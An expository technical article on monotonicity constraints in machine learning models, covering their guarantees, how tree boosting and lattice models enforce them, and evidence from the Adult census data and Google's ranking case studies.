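# Monotonicity constraints as a way to make learned models predictable and auditable

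## What a monotonicity constraint guarantees

A learned model is a function that a computer fits to past cases. It takes inputs (also called features), such as a borrower's income and number of late payments, and returns an output, such as the probability that the borrower will default. A monotonicity constraint requires that the output never fall, or never rise, when one chosen input increases and the others stay the same. Lenders use these constraints in credit scoring, and researchers have tried them in web ranking, particle physics and malware detection.

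Without the constraint, a loan model can give an applicant a lower score after her income rises from $30,000 to $32,000, even if the rest of her application is the same. This can happen without anyone at the bank choosing it, because a flexible model follows its training cases closely. If the bank's records hold only a few people with her profile and an income near $32,000, two or three chance defaults among them can put a dip in the fitted curve.

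Such dips turn up in models fitted to real data. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) used records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders. Only 122 of the training examples were three or more months behind on a payment. Their unconstrained model predicted a lower default rate for people five to six months late than for people two to three months late. Wang and Gupta also trained a neural network to predict who would pass the bar exam from law school entrance score and undergraduate grades alone. At an entrance score of 15, it predicted a better chance of passing for a grade average of 2.7 than for one of 3.5. The network had 19,064 training examples for its two inputs, but few examples in some regions. Clean data can also produce dips. Wang and Gupta point out that one large university that gave every student a 2.7 could distort the curve around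 that value.

A model can violate monotonicity even when its training data does not. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give an example of five bank customers for whom longer contracts and higher incomes always go with equal or larger loans. A small decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions) classifies all five correctly. Yet for an income of 30,000 dollars, it returns "high" at a contract length of 9 and "medium" at a length of 10. None of the five customers combines a short contract with an income that high, so no training example contradicted the "high" prediction.

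### The definition, and the inputs that stay fixed

Split the inputs into a group x that carries the constraint and a group z that does not. A model f is monotone in x if

f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′, for every value of z,

where x ≤ x′ means that no entry of x is larger than the matching entry of x′. For an input that should push the output down, such as late payments in a creditworthiness score, reverse its sign first. If z is empty the model is fully monotone, and otherwise it is partially monotone. Most practical models belong to the partial kind: Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018), in *Monotonic classification*, a survey of the field, note that real problems usually justify the assumption for only some of the inputs. "Never falls" also allows the output to stay flat.

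The same z appears on both sides of the formula, so the other inputs are held fixed. Sharma and Wehrheim also define a stronger version in which the other inputs may change in any way. Almost no useful model could satisfy it, because two applicants with equal incomes would have to get equal scores whatever else was in their files, so the model could use only income. The ordinary definition compares an applicant with a copy of herself with a different income, and a richer applicant may still score below a poorer one who has a better repayment record.

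In practice, the other inputs often change too. *Give Me Some Credit*, a public dataset for predicting default, includes monthly income and a debt ratio as inputs. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) constrains both, and defines the ratio as debt payments, alimony and living costs divided by gross income. If a borrower gets a raise and their costs stay the same, both inputs move in their favour. But if the raise comes with a move to an expensive city, the debt ratio may rise, and the constraints then don't determine which way the score moves.

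### Two consequences

Suppose a model is constrained in every input, with each input oriented so that raising it never lowers the output. If each input has a lower and an upper limit, the output is lowest when every input is at its lower limit and highest when every input is at its upper limit. Two evaluations of the model therefore bound the output for every case within those limits, even with ten inputs at ten levels each, which give ten billion possible cases. The bounds are exact because both are outputs of cases within the limits. For functions in general, standard interval arithmetic can badly overstate the range. *Using Gradual Numbers to Analyze Non-Monotonic Functions of Fuzzy Intervals* (2007) illustrates this with x − x, which interval arithmetic puts between −1 and 1 when x runs from 0 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

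*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) uses the two-corner bound to explain a model's predictions. In its example, a student's final score is the larger of a weighted sum (0.3 for the quiz, 0.6 for the exam, 0.1 for homework) and the mark on an optional project. A student with 10 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on homework and no project gets an A. Suppose the homework and project marks can each vary from 0 to 10. At the low corner, where both are 0, the score is 3 + 6 = 9, just enough for an A. The high corner is also an A, so every combination in between is an A. If the quiz mark can drop to 0 as well, the low corner falls to a C, and if the exam mark can drop to 0 instead, it falls to an E. The quiz and exam marks together are therefore enough to guarantee the A, and both are needed. The procedure takes two runs of the model per input and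 requires no knowledge of the model's internals except that it is monotone.

The bound has two limitations. Over a wide range of inputs, the outputs at the two corners may be too far apart to be useful, for example if they show only that every applicant's risk is between 1% and 95%. In a partially monotone model, each setting of the free inputs also needs its own pair of corners. If three of the ten inputs are free, there are 1,000 settings, which require 2,000 evaluations. That is still very few for ten billion cases, but the number multiplies by ten with each additional free input.

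The constraint also means that if a change to a single case raises some of the increasing inputs and lowers none, the output cannot fall, because the change can be made one input at a time and no step lowers the output. This holds in a partially monotone model too, as long as the unconstrained inputs stay fixed. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, defends strict constraints in risk scoring because if more exposure (say, heavier use of a credit limit) can never improve the score, the directions a borrower gets in a refusal notice are unambiguous. The same property makes a detector harder to fool, since adding suspicious features can never make an item look safer.

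### Hard and soft constraints

Both consequences need the constraint to hold everywhere. One dip inside the range is enough to break the corner bound, and an attacker will look for one. With a hard constraint, the model's design or a proof guarantees that the constraint holds for every possible input. A soft constraint is a penalty during training that makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. Tan adds that the remaining violations depend on the input and are difficult to audit.

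Developers have three broad strategies for monotonicity. They can build it into the model, for instance with trees that reject splits that would violate it, lookup tables with ordered entries (lattices) or networks with non-negative weights. They can penalize violations during training. Or they can train a model freely and verify it afterwards, which is called certification when it yields a proof. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) combines the last two by raising the penalty step by step until the network passes verification. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) argues that existing designs with built-in monotonicity significantly narrow the set of functions a network can learn.

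Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that checking whether an arbitrary trained ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A single pair of inputs can prove a violation, but no known method can quickly confirm the absence of violations in every case. The problem is as hard as certifying that small changes to an input cannot flip a network's answer. Wurm concludes that using designs that are monotone by construction, or repairing violations during training, is a reasonable response.

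Sharma and Wehrheim found that monotonicity violations are common in ordinary models. They trained nine kinds of model on ten datasets and searched the resulting 90 models for pairs of inputs that broke monotonicity. Their method found violations in 68 models, and two simpler searches found violations in nine more. The 68 include two of the ten models trained with LightGBM, a tree-building library, even though they had turned on its monotonicity option. Those two models had only a few violating pairs, which both simpler searches missed. Turning on the option is therefore weaker evidence of monotonicity than a proof, at least for the version they tested.

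Monotonicity constraints in machine learning descend from isotonic regression, a statistical method that fits the closest never-falling curve to a set of observations. Ayer and colleagues published an early version in 1955, and a 1972 book by Barlow and colleagues surveyed the subject. Machine learning researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Ben-David published a monotone rule-based classifier in 1992 and, in 1995, a way of growing decision trees that discourages non-monotone branches. In 1993, Archer and Wang constrained a neural network, and Abu-Mostafa proposed penalizing violations during training. He and Sill developed the penalty idea in 1997, calling it monotonicity hints. Around then Sill also designed a network of maxima and minima that is monotone by construction. These experiments were small. In the table of earlier work in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*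 (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015), no neural network or tree from that decade used more than ten inputs or 550 examples.

### What the constraint leaves open

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, so even a model that gives every applicant the same score satisfies it. The relative sizes of effects can matter a great deal. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) constructs a credit model with two inputs, the number of payments 30 to 59 days late and the number more than 60 days late. The predicted default probability rises with each input, as it should, but it is 50% for a borrower with one of each and 40% for a borrower with two payments more than 60 days late. The first borrower can therefore lower their predicted default probability by letting the shorter delay run past 60 days. Constraints on the individual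 inputs don't prevent this because the change raises one input and lowers the other. Chen and Ye propose a further constraint between pairs of inputs, under which an extra payment more than 60 days late must raise the predicted default probability at least as much as an extra payment 30 to 59 days late.

The constraint also doesn't make an effect causal. It only shapes the fitted function, which can rise with an input that is merely correlated with the real cause. In credit scoring, an applicant who raises such an input gets a better score without becoming more likely to repay. The constraint doesn't guarantee fairness between groups either. Wang and Gupta show that a model that always favours the poorer of two otherwise equal cases can still favour richer ones on average, because of Simpson's paradox. For example, poorer schools could have a better chance of funding within every state, while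 richer schools have a better chance nationally because they cluster in states where funding is more likely.

People choose the direction of a monotonicity constraint, and their choice may be wrong. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Monotonicity Constraints* gives the example of job performance that first rises and then falls with experience. (The guide describes the result of the constraint as an oversimplified linear relationship, but a monotone relationship can be nonlinear as long as it never reverses direction.) Credit data have similar exceptions. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* assumes that risk rises with the number of open loans but exempts the value zero, and it notes that accounts with very low utilization can carry higher risk. When *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) deliberately reversed the constraint directions in several credit datasets,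 the models ranked borrowers much less well and their predicted probabilities got worse.

### Three promises and two measures

Advocates of monotonicity constraints promise that constrained models are easier to inspect, harder to exploit, and more likely to be accepted by experts. The corner bound gives the first promise a mathematical basis, at least when most inputs carry a constraint. The second rests on the one-direction property, so it applies only to people who cannot move inputs the other way. On the third, Gupta and colleagues write that guaranteed monotonicity "can be critical to user confidence", and Cano and colleagues write that experts can accept or reject a model based on its consistency with the constraints. These are claims about how people behave, so they have to be tested in studies of people rather than proved by a theorem.

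All three have to be weighed against any loss in predictive performance. Two measures of performance recur, AUC and calibration. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, such as a borrower who defaulted above one who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model assigns a group of borrowers a 10% risk, about one in ten of them default. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities leaves its AUC unchanged, because the borrowers stay in the same order, but a lender who used the halved probabilities to set interest rates would charge far too little.

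## Predicting income from the Adult census data

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) contains records for 48,842 people in the United States, which Barry Becker extracted from 1994 Census Bureau data. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset suits work on monotonicity because its inputs include schooling and weekly working hours, and few people would expect an increase in either to lower predicted income.

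Each person has 14 inputs: age, type of employer, education (once as a name and once as a number), marital status, occupation, relationship within the household, race, sex, capital gains, capital losses, weekly working hours, native country, and "fnlwgt". The last is a survey weight rather than a trait of the person. According to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, the Census Bureau sets it so that its sample matches independent estimates of the population. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) reports that about 75% of the people in the table earn less than $50,000. A model that predicts "below" for everyone is therefore right about 75% of the time.

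In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the Adult dataset to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households, rather than a full census. They criticize its age and thin documentation, but they object mainly to the $50,000 threshold. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Black people and women in the data are easy to classify because so few of them earned more than $50,000. A simple logistic regression is right for 85% of people overall but for 92.7% of women. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, accuracy changed substantially. They built larger replacement datasets from newer surveys, but Adult remains in use. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) lists it among three datasets that serve as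 a de facto benchmark in fairness research.

### How a tree obeys the constraint

Much of the work on Adult uses gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each tree assigns a person a number, and a rising curve turns the sum into a probability. To grow a tree, the program tries many yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person works more than 40 hours a week, and uses the one that reduces the error most to split people into two branches. It keeps splitting the branches in the same way, and the values at the final ones (the leaves) are the tree's outputs.

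Suppose longer hours must never lower the prediction. The program tests a split at 40 hours, and the best-fitting values are −0.4 for people who work shorter hours and 0.6 for people who work longer ones. The value for longer hours is higher, so the program allows the split. If the values were reversed, it would reject the split and look for another.

This check is not enough, because later splits replace the branch values. For example, the program might next separate employees from the self-employed. Among people with short hours, employees get −1.1 and the self-employed get 0.3. Among people with long hours, employees get 1.0 and the self-employed get 0.2. If the groups are equally large, the branch averages are still −0.4 and 0.6. But when a self-employed person goes from 35 to 45 hours, their value now drops from 0.3 to 0.2, even though the split on hours was in the right order.

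To prevent this, the program takes the midpoint of the two branch values, which is (−0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.1. Values under the short-hours branch may not exceed 0.1, and values under the long-hours branch may not be less than 0.1. The value of 0.3 breaks the first rule, so the program either rejects that split or lowers the value to 0.1, depending on the implementation. Later splits add further bounds. If the short-hours branch is split again at 20 hours, giving −0.8 and 0, the new midpoint is −0.4. Values for people who work less than 20 hours must then stay at or below −0.4, and values for those who work between 20 and 40 hours must stay between −0.4 and 0.1.

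A programming-forum answer, *how does xgboost enforce monotonicity constraints*, gives pseudocode for LightGBM, the library whose constrained models Sharma and Wehrheim tested. The pseudocode follows the same steps of checking both values against the inherited bounds, checking their order, and computing the midpoint. A newer variant doesn't reject splits whose values are in the wrong order. For trees that predict several outputs at once, *Monotonic Constraints*, from the documentation of the XGBoost tree library, describes giving both branches the same value for any output whose order is wrong.

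The midpoint rule makes each tree monotone in hours. Two people who differ only in their hours give the same answers to questions about other inputs, so they follow the same path through a tree unless a question about hours separates them. After that, the person with fewer hours can only reach leaves at or below the midpoint, and the other person can only reach leaves at or above it. The sum of the trees is monotone too, because if no tree's contribution falls when hours go up, the total cannot fall either. The predicted probability rises with the total, so it is also monotone in hours.

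The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. Auguste and colleagues give an example in which the output must rise from left to right. The first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, so LightGBM caps everything on the left at the midpoint, 0.45. A second split divides the right side into an upper part, with value 0.5, and a lower part, with value 0.8. Some points at the lower left have a true value of 0.7. Predicting 0.7 for them would satisfy the constraint, since the points directly to their right get 0.8, but the cap limits their prediction to 0.45. Auguste and colleagues propose two replacements. The faster one caps the left side at the lowest value on the right, 0.5. The slower one compares only leaves that a case could move between by changing the constrained input, which allows the prediction of 0.7.

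They tested these methods on Adult with constraints on age, education and weekly hours. Their best version, which also discourages constrained splits near the top of a tree, reduced the model's error measure by up to 1% early in training, but by only about 0.1% at the model's best point. The midpoint rule therefore did little harm on this dataset, at least with trees only five levels deep. LightGBM still uses that rule by default, although its documentation says it "over-constrains the predictions", and offers the two less restrictive methods as options. In XGBoost, the constraint can also eliminate every candidate split at some point in a tree, which leaves the tree shallower than it should be.

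An auditor also needs to know which other training options were on. LightGBM has an option to fit a sloping line in each leaf instead of a single value. With this option on, LightGBM enforces the constraint when it chooses splits but not when it fits the lines. The proof above applies only when each leaf holds a single value, so a model trained this way can violate the constraint.

### The drop after age 60

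YDF's *Monotonic*, a tutorial for a Google library of tree-based models, trains gradient-boosted trees on 22,792 people from Adult. It requires predicted income to rise with age and weekly hours. Without constraints, the same model's average output falls with age after 60. The age constraint removes this fall.

The constraint also changes which inputs the trees split on. Age appears in 384 splits of the constrained model, down from 850, and weekly hours in 283, down from 539. The survey weight, already the most common input, rises from 920 splits to 1,283, although it has almost no effect on accuracy according to the tutorial's importance scores. With only two inputs constrained, the model can still fit noise in the others.

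It is harder to say whether the fall after 60 was noise. It may have been, because the survey includes fewer working people at high ages, which makes chance dips more likely. Adult also leaves out most of the effect of retirement, the obvious reason to think the fall was real. Becker kept only people with more than zero weekly working hours, so anyone who had stopped work completely is missing. People who have cut their hours are included, but hours are a separate input to the model, so the constraint compares people of different ages who work the same hours.

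Some real effects could remain after that comparison. People may move from senior positions to lighter ones within the same broad occupational category. High earners may also retire earlier because they can afford to, which would leave lower earners among those still working at 68. The data would then show a real fall even if nobody's pay went down with age. A survey from a single year also mixes the effect of ageing with differences between generations. This doesn't matter much for prediction, since a pattern that holds for new people is useful whatever its cause, but it matters more if someone reads the curve as a description of a typical career.

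The direct way to settle the question would be to hold out people over 60 from the training data and see which model predicts their incomes better. The tutorial doesn't do this or compare the two models' accuracy at all. A weaker check would be to draw a confidence band around the age curve and see whether a rising curve fits inside. But a wide band can contain a rising curve even when the estimated curve falls everywhere, as *Multiple testing of a function's monotonicity* (2026) explains using earnings and education in a sample of 29,501 people from the 2000 census. Such a result only means that the data are too sparse to rule out a rise, and data on workers over 60 are likely to be sparse.

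The training procedure cannot distinguish noise from a real effect. XGBoost's documentation illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally, with simulated data whose output is a rising line plus a wave. The unconstrained model recovers the wave well, but the constrained model flattens it, even though the wave is part of the formula that generated the data.

Where the share of high earners falls with age, a model whose predictions cannot fall with age does best by keeping them flat. Suppose that 40% of people aged 55 to 60 earn more than $50,000, but only 20% of people over 60 do, and that the two groups are equally large. The constrained model's best prediction is 30% for both groups, which is too low for the younger group and too high for the older one. Accuracy would not reveal this error, because all three percentages are below 50%, so the models with and without the constraint would both predict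 "below $50,000" for everyone in the two groups. A calibration check by age group would reveal it.

Researchers who use Adult disagree about whether to constrain age. Auguste and colleagues list it among the inputs that should increase predicted income, while the Google researchers who ran the lattice experiment described below left it unconstrained. A compromise is to split age into two inputs, one that counts years up to 60 and another that counts years after 60, and to constrain only the first. Predicted income then cannot dip at 35 but can still fall after 60. Constraining an input in the wrong direction can make a model much worse. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, reversed constraints reduced AUC by 2.5% to 21.2%.

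### Why a rising average is not proof

The YDF tutorial checks the constraint with a partial dependence plot, a curve of the model's average output as one input varies. To draw one for age, the program takes a sample of people, sets everyone's age to 20, leaves their other inputs unchanged and averages the model's outputs. It then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. The curve's value at age a is the expected value of f(a, Z), where f is the model and Z stands for all the other inputs (scikit-learn documentation, *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*).

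The average output can rise while the output falls for many people. For example, between ages 40 and 60, the predicted chance of a high income could rise from 0.2 to 0.6 for half of the people and fall from 0.5 to 0.3 for the other half. The average would rise from 0.35 to 0.45, so the plot would show a rising line even though the model violates the constraint for half of the people. Violations that affect a smaller group are even easier to miss. If the output falls by 0.3 for one person in ten, a rise of 0.04 for everyone else is enough to keep the average going up.

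A partial dependence plot can therefore only disprove monotonicity. If the average falls anywhere, the output must fall for at least one person in the sample, so the unconstrained model's plot is good evidence that it violates the constraint after 60. The constrained model's rising plot is much weaker evidence that it is monotonic. The tutorial also draws its plots from a 10% sample of the test data, which could leave out a small group entirely.

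Individual conditional expectation plots partly solve this problem by showing one line per person instead of a single average. In a scikit-learn example with temperature as the input, some lines are flat while others fall above 35 degrees Celsius, a difference that is lost in the average. One falling line is enough to show a violation. But the plots cover only the people in the sample and the values on the grid, so they can't show that the constraint holds for every possible person.

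For trees, the proof comes from how the program builds them. An auditor who doesn't trust the program can check each finished tree by finding every pair of leaves that a person could move between by getting older while all other inputs stay the same. The leaf for the higher age must never have the lower value. If every tree passes, their sum also never decreases with age. This takes more work than looking at a plot, but the number of pairs is finite and the result covers everyone.

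### What accuracy on Adult can show

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers at Google, contains the best-known experiment with constraints on Adult. The researchers required predicted income to rise with capital gains, weekly hours and education. They added a fourth constraint for what they call the gender wage gap, which in effect means the model can never give a woman a higher chance of a high income than a man with the same other inputs. This may have been reasonable as a description of incomes in 1994. In a model that decides who gets a loan or a job interview, it would guarantee that women never score higher than otherwise identical men.

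"Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions", by Seungil You and colleagues, compares its deep lattice network, which stacks several layers of lookup tables, with two other models. One is "crystals", an earlier, simpler combination of small lookup tables, and the other is a min-max network of the kind Sill designed in the 1990s. The training set had 26,065 people and the test set had 16,281.

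| Model (all with the four constraints) | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | 40,549 | 86.08% |
| Crystals | 3,360 | 85.87% |
| Min-max network | 57,330 | 84.63% |

All three models are constrained, and the paper by You and colleagues gives no result on Adult for an unconstrained model. The experiment therefore shows which constrained design did best, but not how the constraints affected accuracy. Google researchers had earlier tested a single lookup table with and without the same four constraints. Without them, the table was right for 86.34% of the training cases and 84.96% of the test cases. With them, training accuracy fell slightly to 86.29% and test accuracy rose to 85.36%. Constraints that remove noise should have this effect, because a model that can't fit accidental dips does a little worse on the cases it has seen and better on new ones. The result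 doesn't bear on the drop after 60, since age was unconstrained in both versions.

The deep lattice network's lead over crystals is 0.21 percentage points, or about 34 of the 16,281 people in the test set, and could be due to chance. Suppose the two models gave different answers for 4% of the test set, about 650 people. One model is right and the other wrong for each of these people, so if the models were equally good, the outcome would resemble 650 coin tosses, and one side would lead by 34 or more about one time in five. The gain from the constraints in the earlier experiment was 0.40 points on a test set of 9,769, or about 39 people. Under the same assumption, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. The min-max network trails the deep lattice network by 1.45 points, or about 236 people, which is too many to plausibly attribute to chance.

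Larger datasets would help. One of the replacements Ding and colleagues built uses the same $50,000 threshold and covers 1,664,500 people. If a fifth of them were in the test set, a lead of 0.21 points would be about 700 people, roughly six times the typical chance fluctuation under the 4% assumption.

In a recent comparison on Adult, a model with a looser monotonicity constraint predicted income slightly better than a strict one. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model*, tested nine methods with four constrained inputs, running each ten times. AUC ranged from 0.751 to 0.789, and the best was their own looser method. It assumes a hidden quantity that raises both the constrained inputs and the chance of a high income. Its prediction must rise with that quantity but need not rise with each input separately. Their strict version reached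 0.784 and was behind the looser one in all 16 settings they tried for both.

Tang and colleagues attribute the gap to real relationships not always being strictly monotone. This is plausible, but relaxing the constraint can't explain the ranking by itself. The other two methods without a guarantee, which penalize violations during training, scored 0.751 and 0.766, lower than five of the six strict methods. The comparison shows a small advantage for one way of relaxing the constraint. It includes no unconstrained model, so it doesn't measure how much monotonicity reduces performance on Adult overall.

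Even a precise measurement of overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy within particular groups. If a wrong constraint on age lowered accuracy by four percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of the test set, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points. That is about the same as the gap between the two best models in the table above, and an evaluator who saw only overall accuracy could easily dismiss it as chance.

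## Ranking and scoring systems built from lookup tables

Google researchers developed the lookup tables used in the Adult comparisons to handle ranking and scoring tasks, such as deciding how well an advertisement fits a search or which video to suggest next. These models, called lattices, store outputs at the points of a regular grid and interpolate between them. Gupta and colleagues compare them to the tables of sines in the back of old textbooks. A person can judge whether each stored number makes sense because it is the model's output for one combination of inputs, whereas a single weight in a neural network usually has no such direct meaning.

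### A table with four entries

Suppose a model scores whether two listings describe the same business. It uses the similarity of their titles and of their street names, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest possible lattice has one number for each corner. The values below come from an example by Gupta and colleagues, with labels added.

| | Titles differ (0) | Titles match (1) |
|---|---|---|
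| **Streets match (1)** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Streets differ (0)** | 0 | 1 |

For anything in between, the model takes a weighted average of the four corners, and nearer corners get more weight. With t for title similarity and s for street similarity, the score is

f(t, s) = (1 − t)(1 − s) · 0 + t(1 − s) · 1 + (1 − t)s · 0.4 + ts · 0.4.

At t = 0.75 and s = 0.5, the weights are 0.125, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375, and the score is 0.575.

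Comparing neighbouring corners shows whether the table is monotonic. From left to right, the values rise from 0 to 1 in the bottom row and stay at 0.4 in the top row, so the score never falls as the titles become more similar. From bottom to top, the left column rises from 0 to 0.4, but the right column falls from 1 to 0.4, so the model violates monotonicity in street similarity. For the pair with t = 0.75, raising s from 0.5 to 1 lowers the score from 0.575 to 0.4.

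Gupta and colleagues prove that this comparison is all an auditor needs. A lattice never falls with an input if, and only if, no table value falls between neighbouring grid points along that input. The condition is necessary because the output at a grid point is the stored value itself, so two neighbours in the wrong order are already a violation. It is sufficient because the slope at any point is a weighted average of the differences between neighbours. In the example, the slope in s is

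(1 − t)(0.4 − 0) + t(0.4 − 1) = 0.4 − t.

The weights 1 − t and t are never negative, so the slope cannot be negative when both differences are zero or more. Here one difference is −0.6, and the score falls as street similarity rises whenever t is above 0.4.

Because the condition is both necessary and sufficient, enforcing it excludes no monotone table. The midpoint rule for trees excludes some monotone trees, and simple rules for polynomials also exclude some monotone polynomials. For example, x + y − xy never falls as x or y increases from 0 to 1, but a rule requiring positive coefficients would forbid it. Written as a lattice, the same function has corner values 0, 1, 1 and 1, which are in the required order.

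### What happens with more inputs

A lattice with D inputs and two grid points for each has 2^D entries, so every additional input doubles the size of the table. Each input has 2^(D−1) pairs of neighbouring entries, so constraining all the inputs takes D · 2^(D−1) comparisons.

| Inputs | Table entries | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 |
| 9 | 512 | 2,304 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
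| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

With 16 inputs, a computer can still easily check that the table is monotonic, which takes half a million comparisons. Nobody will read all 65,536 numbers in the table, but an auditor can still look up the corners nearest to a disputed case.

Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 inputs because of memory. Speed of use is less of a problem, because a faster form of interpolation uses only D + 1 corners for each case, where D is the number of inputs, and the same ordering condition makes it monotone. At 20 inputs it takes 750 nanoseconds, while averaging all the corners takes about 12 milliseconds. The constraints slow training because the program has to put the table back in order as it learns. Gupta and colleagues report that training generally runs at least ten times faster without them.

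Transforming each input before it enters the lattice can keep the table small. A calibrator does this for one input, using a curve made of straight segments. In the business-matching model, the calibrator for distance was roughly logarithmic, so an extra 100 metres matters much more between nearby addresses than between distant ones. Without the calibrator, the lattice would need more grid points along the distance axis to capture the same curve. A calibrator can also assign numbers to categories, such as countries, or to a missing value. If the calibrator's curve never falls and the lattice is monotone, the combination is monotone too.

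Calibrators can greatly reduce the number of parameters a lattice model needs. For scoring advertisements with five inputs, the best lattice without calibrators needed four grid points per input, or 1,024 parameters in all. With calibrators, it needed only two grid points per input, and the whole model had 57 parameters. The smaller model's accuracy was 78.7%, against 78.4% for the larger one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

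Even with calibrators, a lattice doubles in size with each added input. Deep lattice networks avoid this by using many small lattices instead of one large one. Seungil You and colleagues build them from three kinds of layer: calibrators, which reshape single numbers; linear layers, which form weighted sums; and lattice layers, which combine a few numbers at a time. On one problem with 49 inputs, a single lattice would have needed 2^49 entries, about 560 trillion. Their best network used 30 lattices with five inputs each and had 27,903 parameters across all its layers.

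Such a network stays monotonic by tracking which values depend on constrained inputs. The linear layer keeps the constrained inputs separate from the free ones and gives them only non-negative weights. If a lattice receives at least one constrained input, the program treats its output as a constrained input to the next layer. No step between a constrained input and the final score can reverse the direction of a change, so raising that input never lowers the score. Free inputs can enter the same lattices and may raise or lower the score.

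Stacking layers makes the tables harder to interpret. An entry in a middle layer is the output for a mixture of inputs, perhaps 0.8 times one calibrated input plus 1.3 times another, rather than for a recognizable case. TensorFlow's documentation describes each layer as easy to understand because its parameters are its outputs, which is true of a single calibrated lattice with a few named inputs but much less true of a six-layer network. The guarantee of direction still holds, and so does the corner bound.

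*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) argues that lattices scale poorly to many inputs and are structurally rigid, and that interpolation makes the relationship between input and output step-wise. The scaling criticism is right for a single lattice but weaker for a network of small ones. The claim about steps is hard to accept, since interpolated outputs change continuously, though they can have kinks at the grid points.

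### Google's case studies

Gupta and colleagues tested lattices on five problems with between 8,000 and 400 million training examples. Application engineers chose the constraints and confirmed that they expected or wanted the output to move in one direction as an input increased. The paper usually compared the lattices with a random forest, which averages many decision trees trained on random parts of the data and doesn't guarantee monotonicity. Three of the problems allow a direct comparison between the two.

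| Task | Inputs (constrained) | Training examples | Linear model | Random forest | Monotone lattice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same business? | 9 (7) | 8,000 | 66.6% | 81.2% | 81.9% |
| Does an advertisement match a search? | 5 (5) | 235,996 | 77.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Should a web page show a certain element? | 16 (15) | 20,000 | 54.6% | 61.3% | 63.0% |

The accuracies in the last row are low because nearly all the test cases were known to be difficult. The lattice's lead over the random forest there was statistically significant. The two models were about equal on advertisements.

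These figures don't isolate the effect of the constraints, because a lattice and a forest differ in other ways. In a fourth problem, which combined two systems' predictions about users, Gupta and colleagues imposed no constraints, and the lattice still did slightly better than the forest, improving on the weaker system's accuracy by 9.7% compared with 9.3%.

The business-matching study compares the same lattice with and without constraints. Removing them lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 81.4%, a difference of about 20 of the 4,000 test cases. Gupta and colleagues found the drop statistically significant and attribute it to the small training set, on which an unconstrained model can more easily fit noise. They tuned the model's other settings with the constraints on and left them unchanged for this test, which may have slightly favoured the constrained version.

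Engineers preferred a business-matching score that keeps rising to one that is flat in places, because the score also ranks the candidates that pass the threshold. They rejected a simple tree model for advertisements for the same reason. That model added up hundreds of trees with one split each, so its output changed only in steps, and many advertisements tied. In live experiments, scores near the edge of a step also jumped when an input changed slightly. The model was only 75.4% accurate, but a more accurate model with stepped output would still have produced ties. A lattice is continuous and can be strictly increasing, so it avoids both the ties and the jumps.

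In the largest study, the model ranked YouTube videos to watch next. Its lattice had 12 inputs, such as how often people watched the two videos in the same session, with three grid points for each, giving 531,441 entries and more than four million comparisons between neighbouring entries. The training data consisted of 400 million pairs of videos. In half of them, a user had skipped a suggestion and clicked the one directly below it, so the model learned to prefer the clicked video. The other half paired a clicked video with one ten places lower, to keep the new ranking close to the old one.

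On held-out click data, the unconstrained lattice ordered about 0.5% more of the pairs correctly. In live experiments, however, the constrained models did better on measures of user engagement. Gupta and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the data was collected. People can click only on videos that the existing system has placed near the top, so the logs cover a narrow part of the possible inputs. An unconstrained model can distort its table where data is sparse to fit the regions with more data slightly better. This improves its score on similar logs, but a live system has to rank all the candidates, including those in the sparse regions.

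This is the best evidence in the paper that monotonicity helps in practice, and the explanation is convincing. But Gupta and colleagues don't publish the live results or say how large the improvement was. They also concede that the constraints describe taste imperfectly. More views usually make a video a better suggestion, but a hugely popular video eventually loses its appeal.

The engineers also use a constraint to impose a policy rather than to correct for noise. Users may prefer fresh videos in the long run and still click on familiar ones, so a model trained on clicks would learn to favour old videos. Requiring that the score never fall as freshness increases prevents this. Because the data may contradict the policy, accuracy on clicks is the wrong way to judge the constraint.

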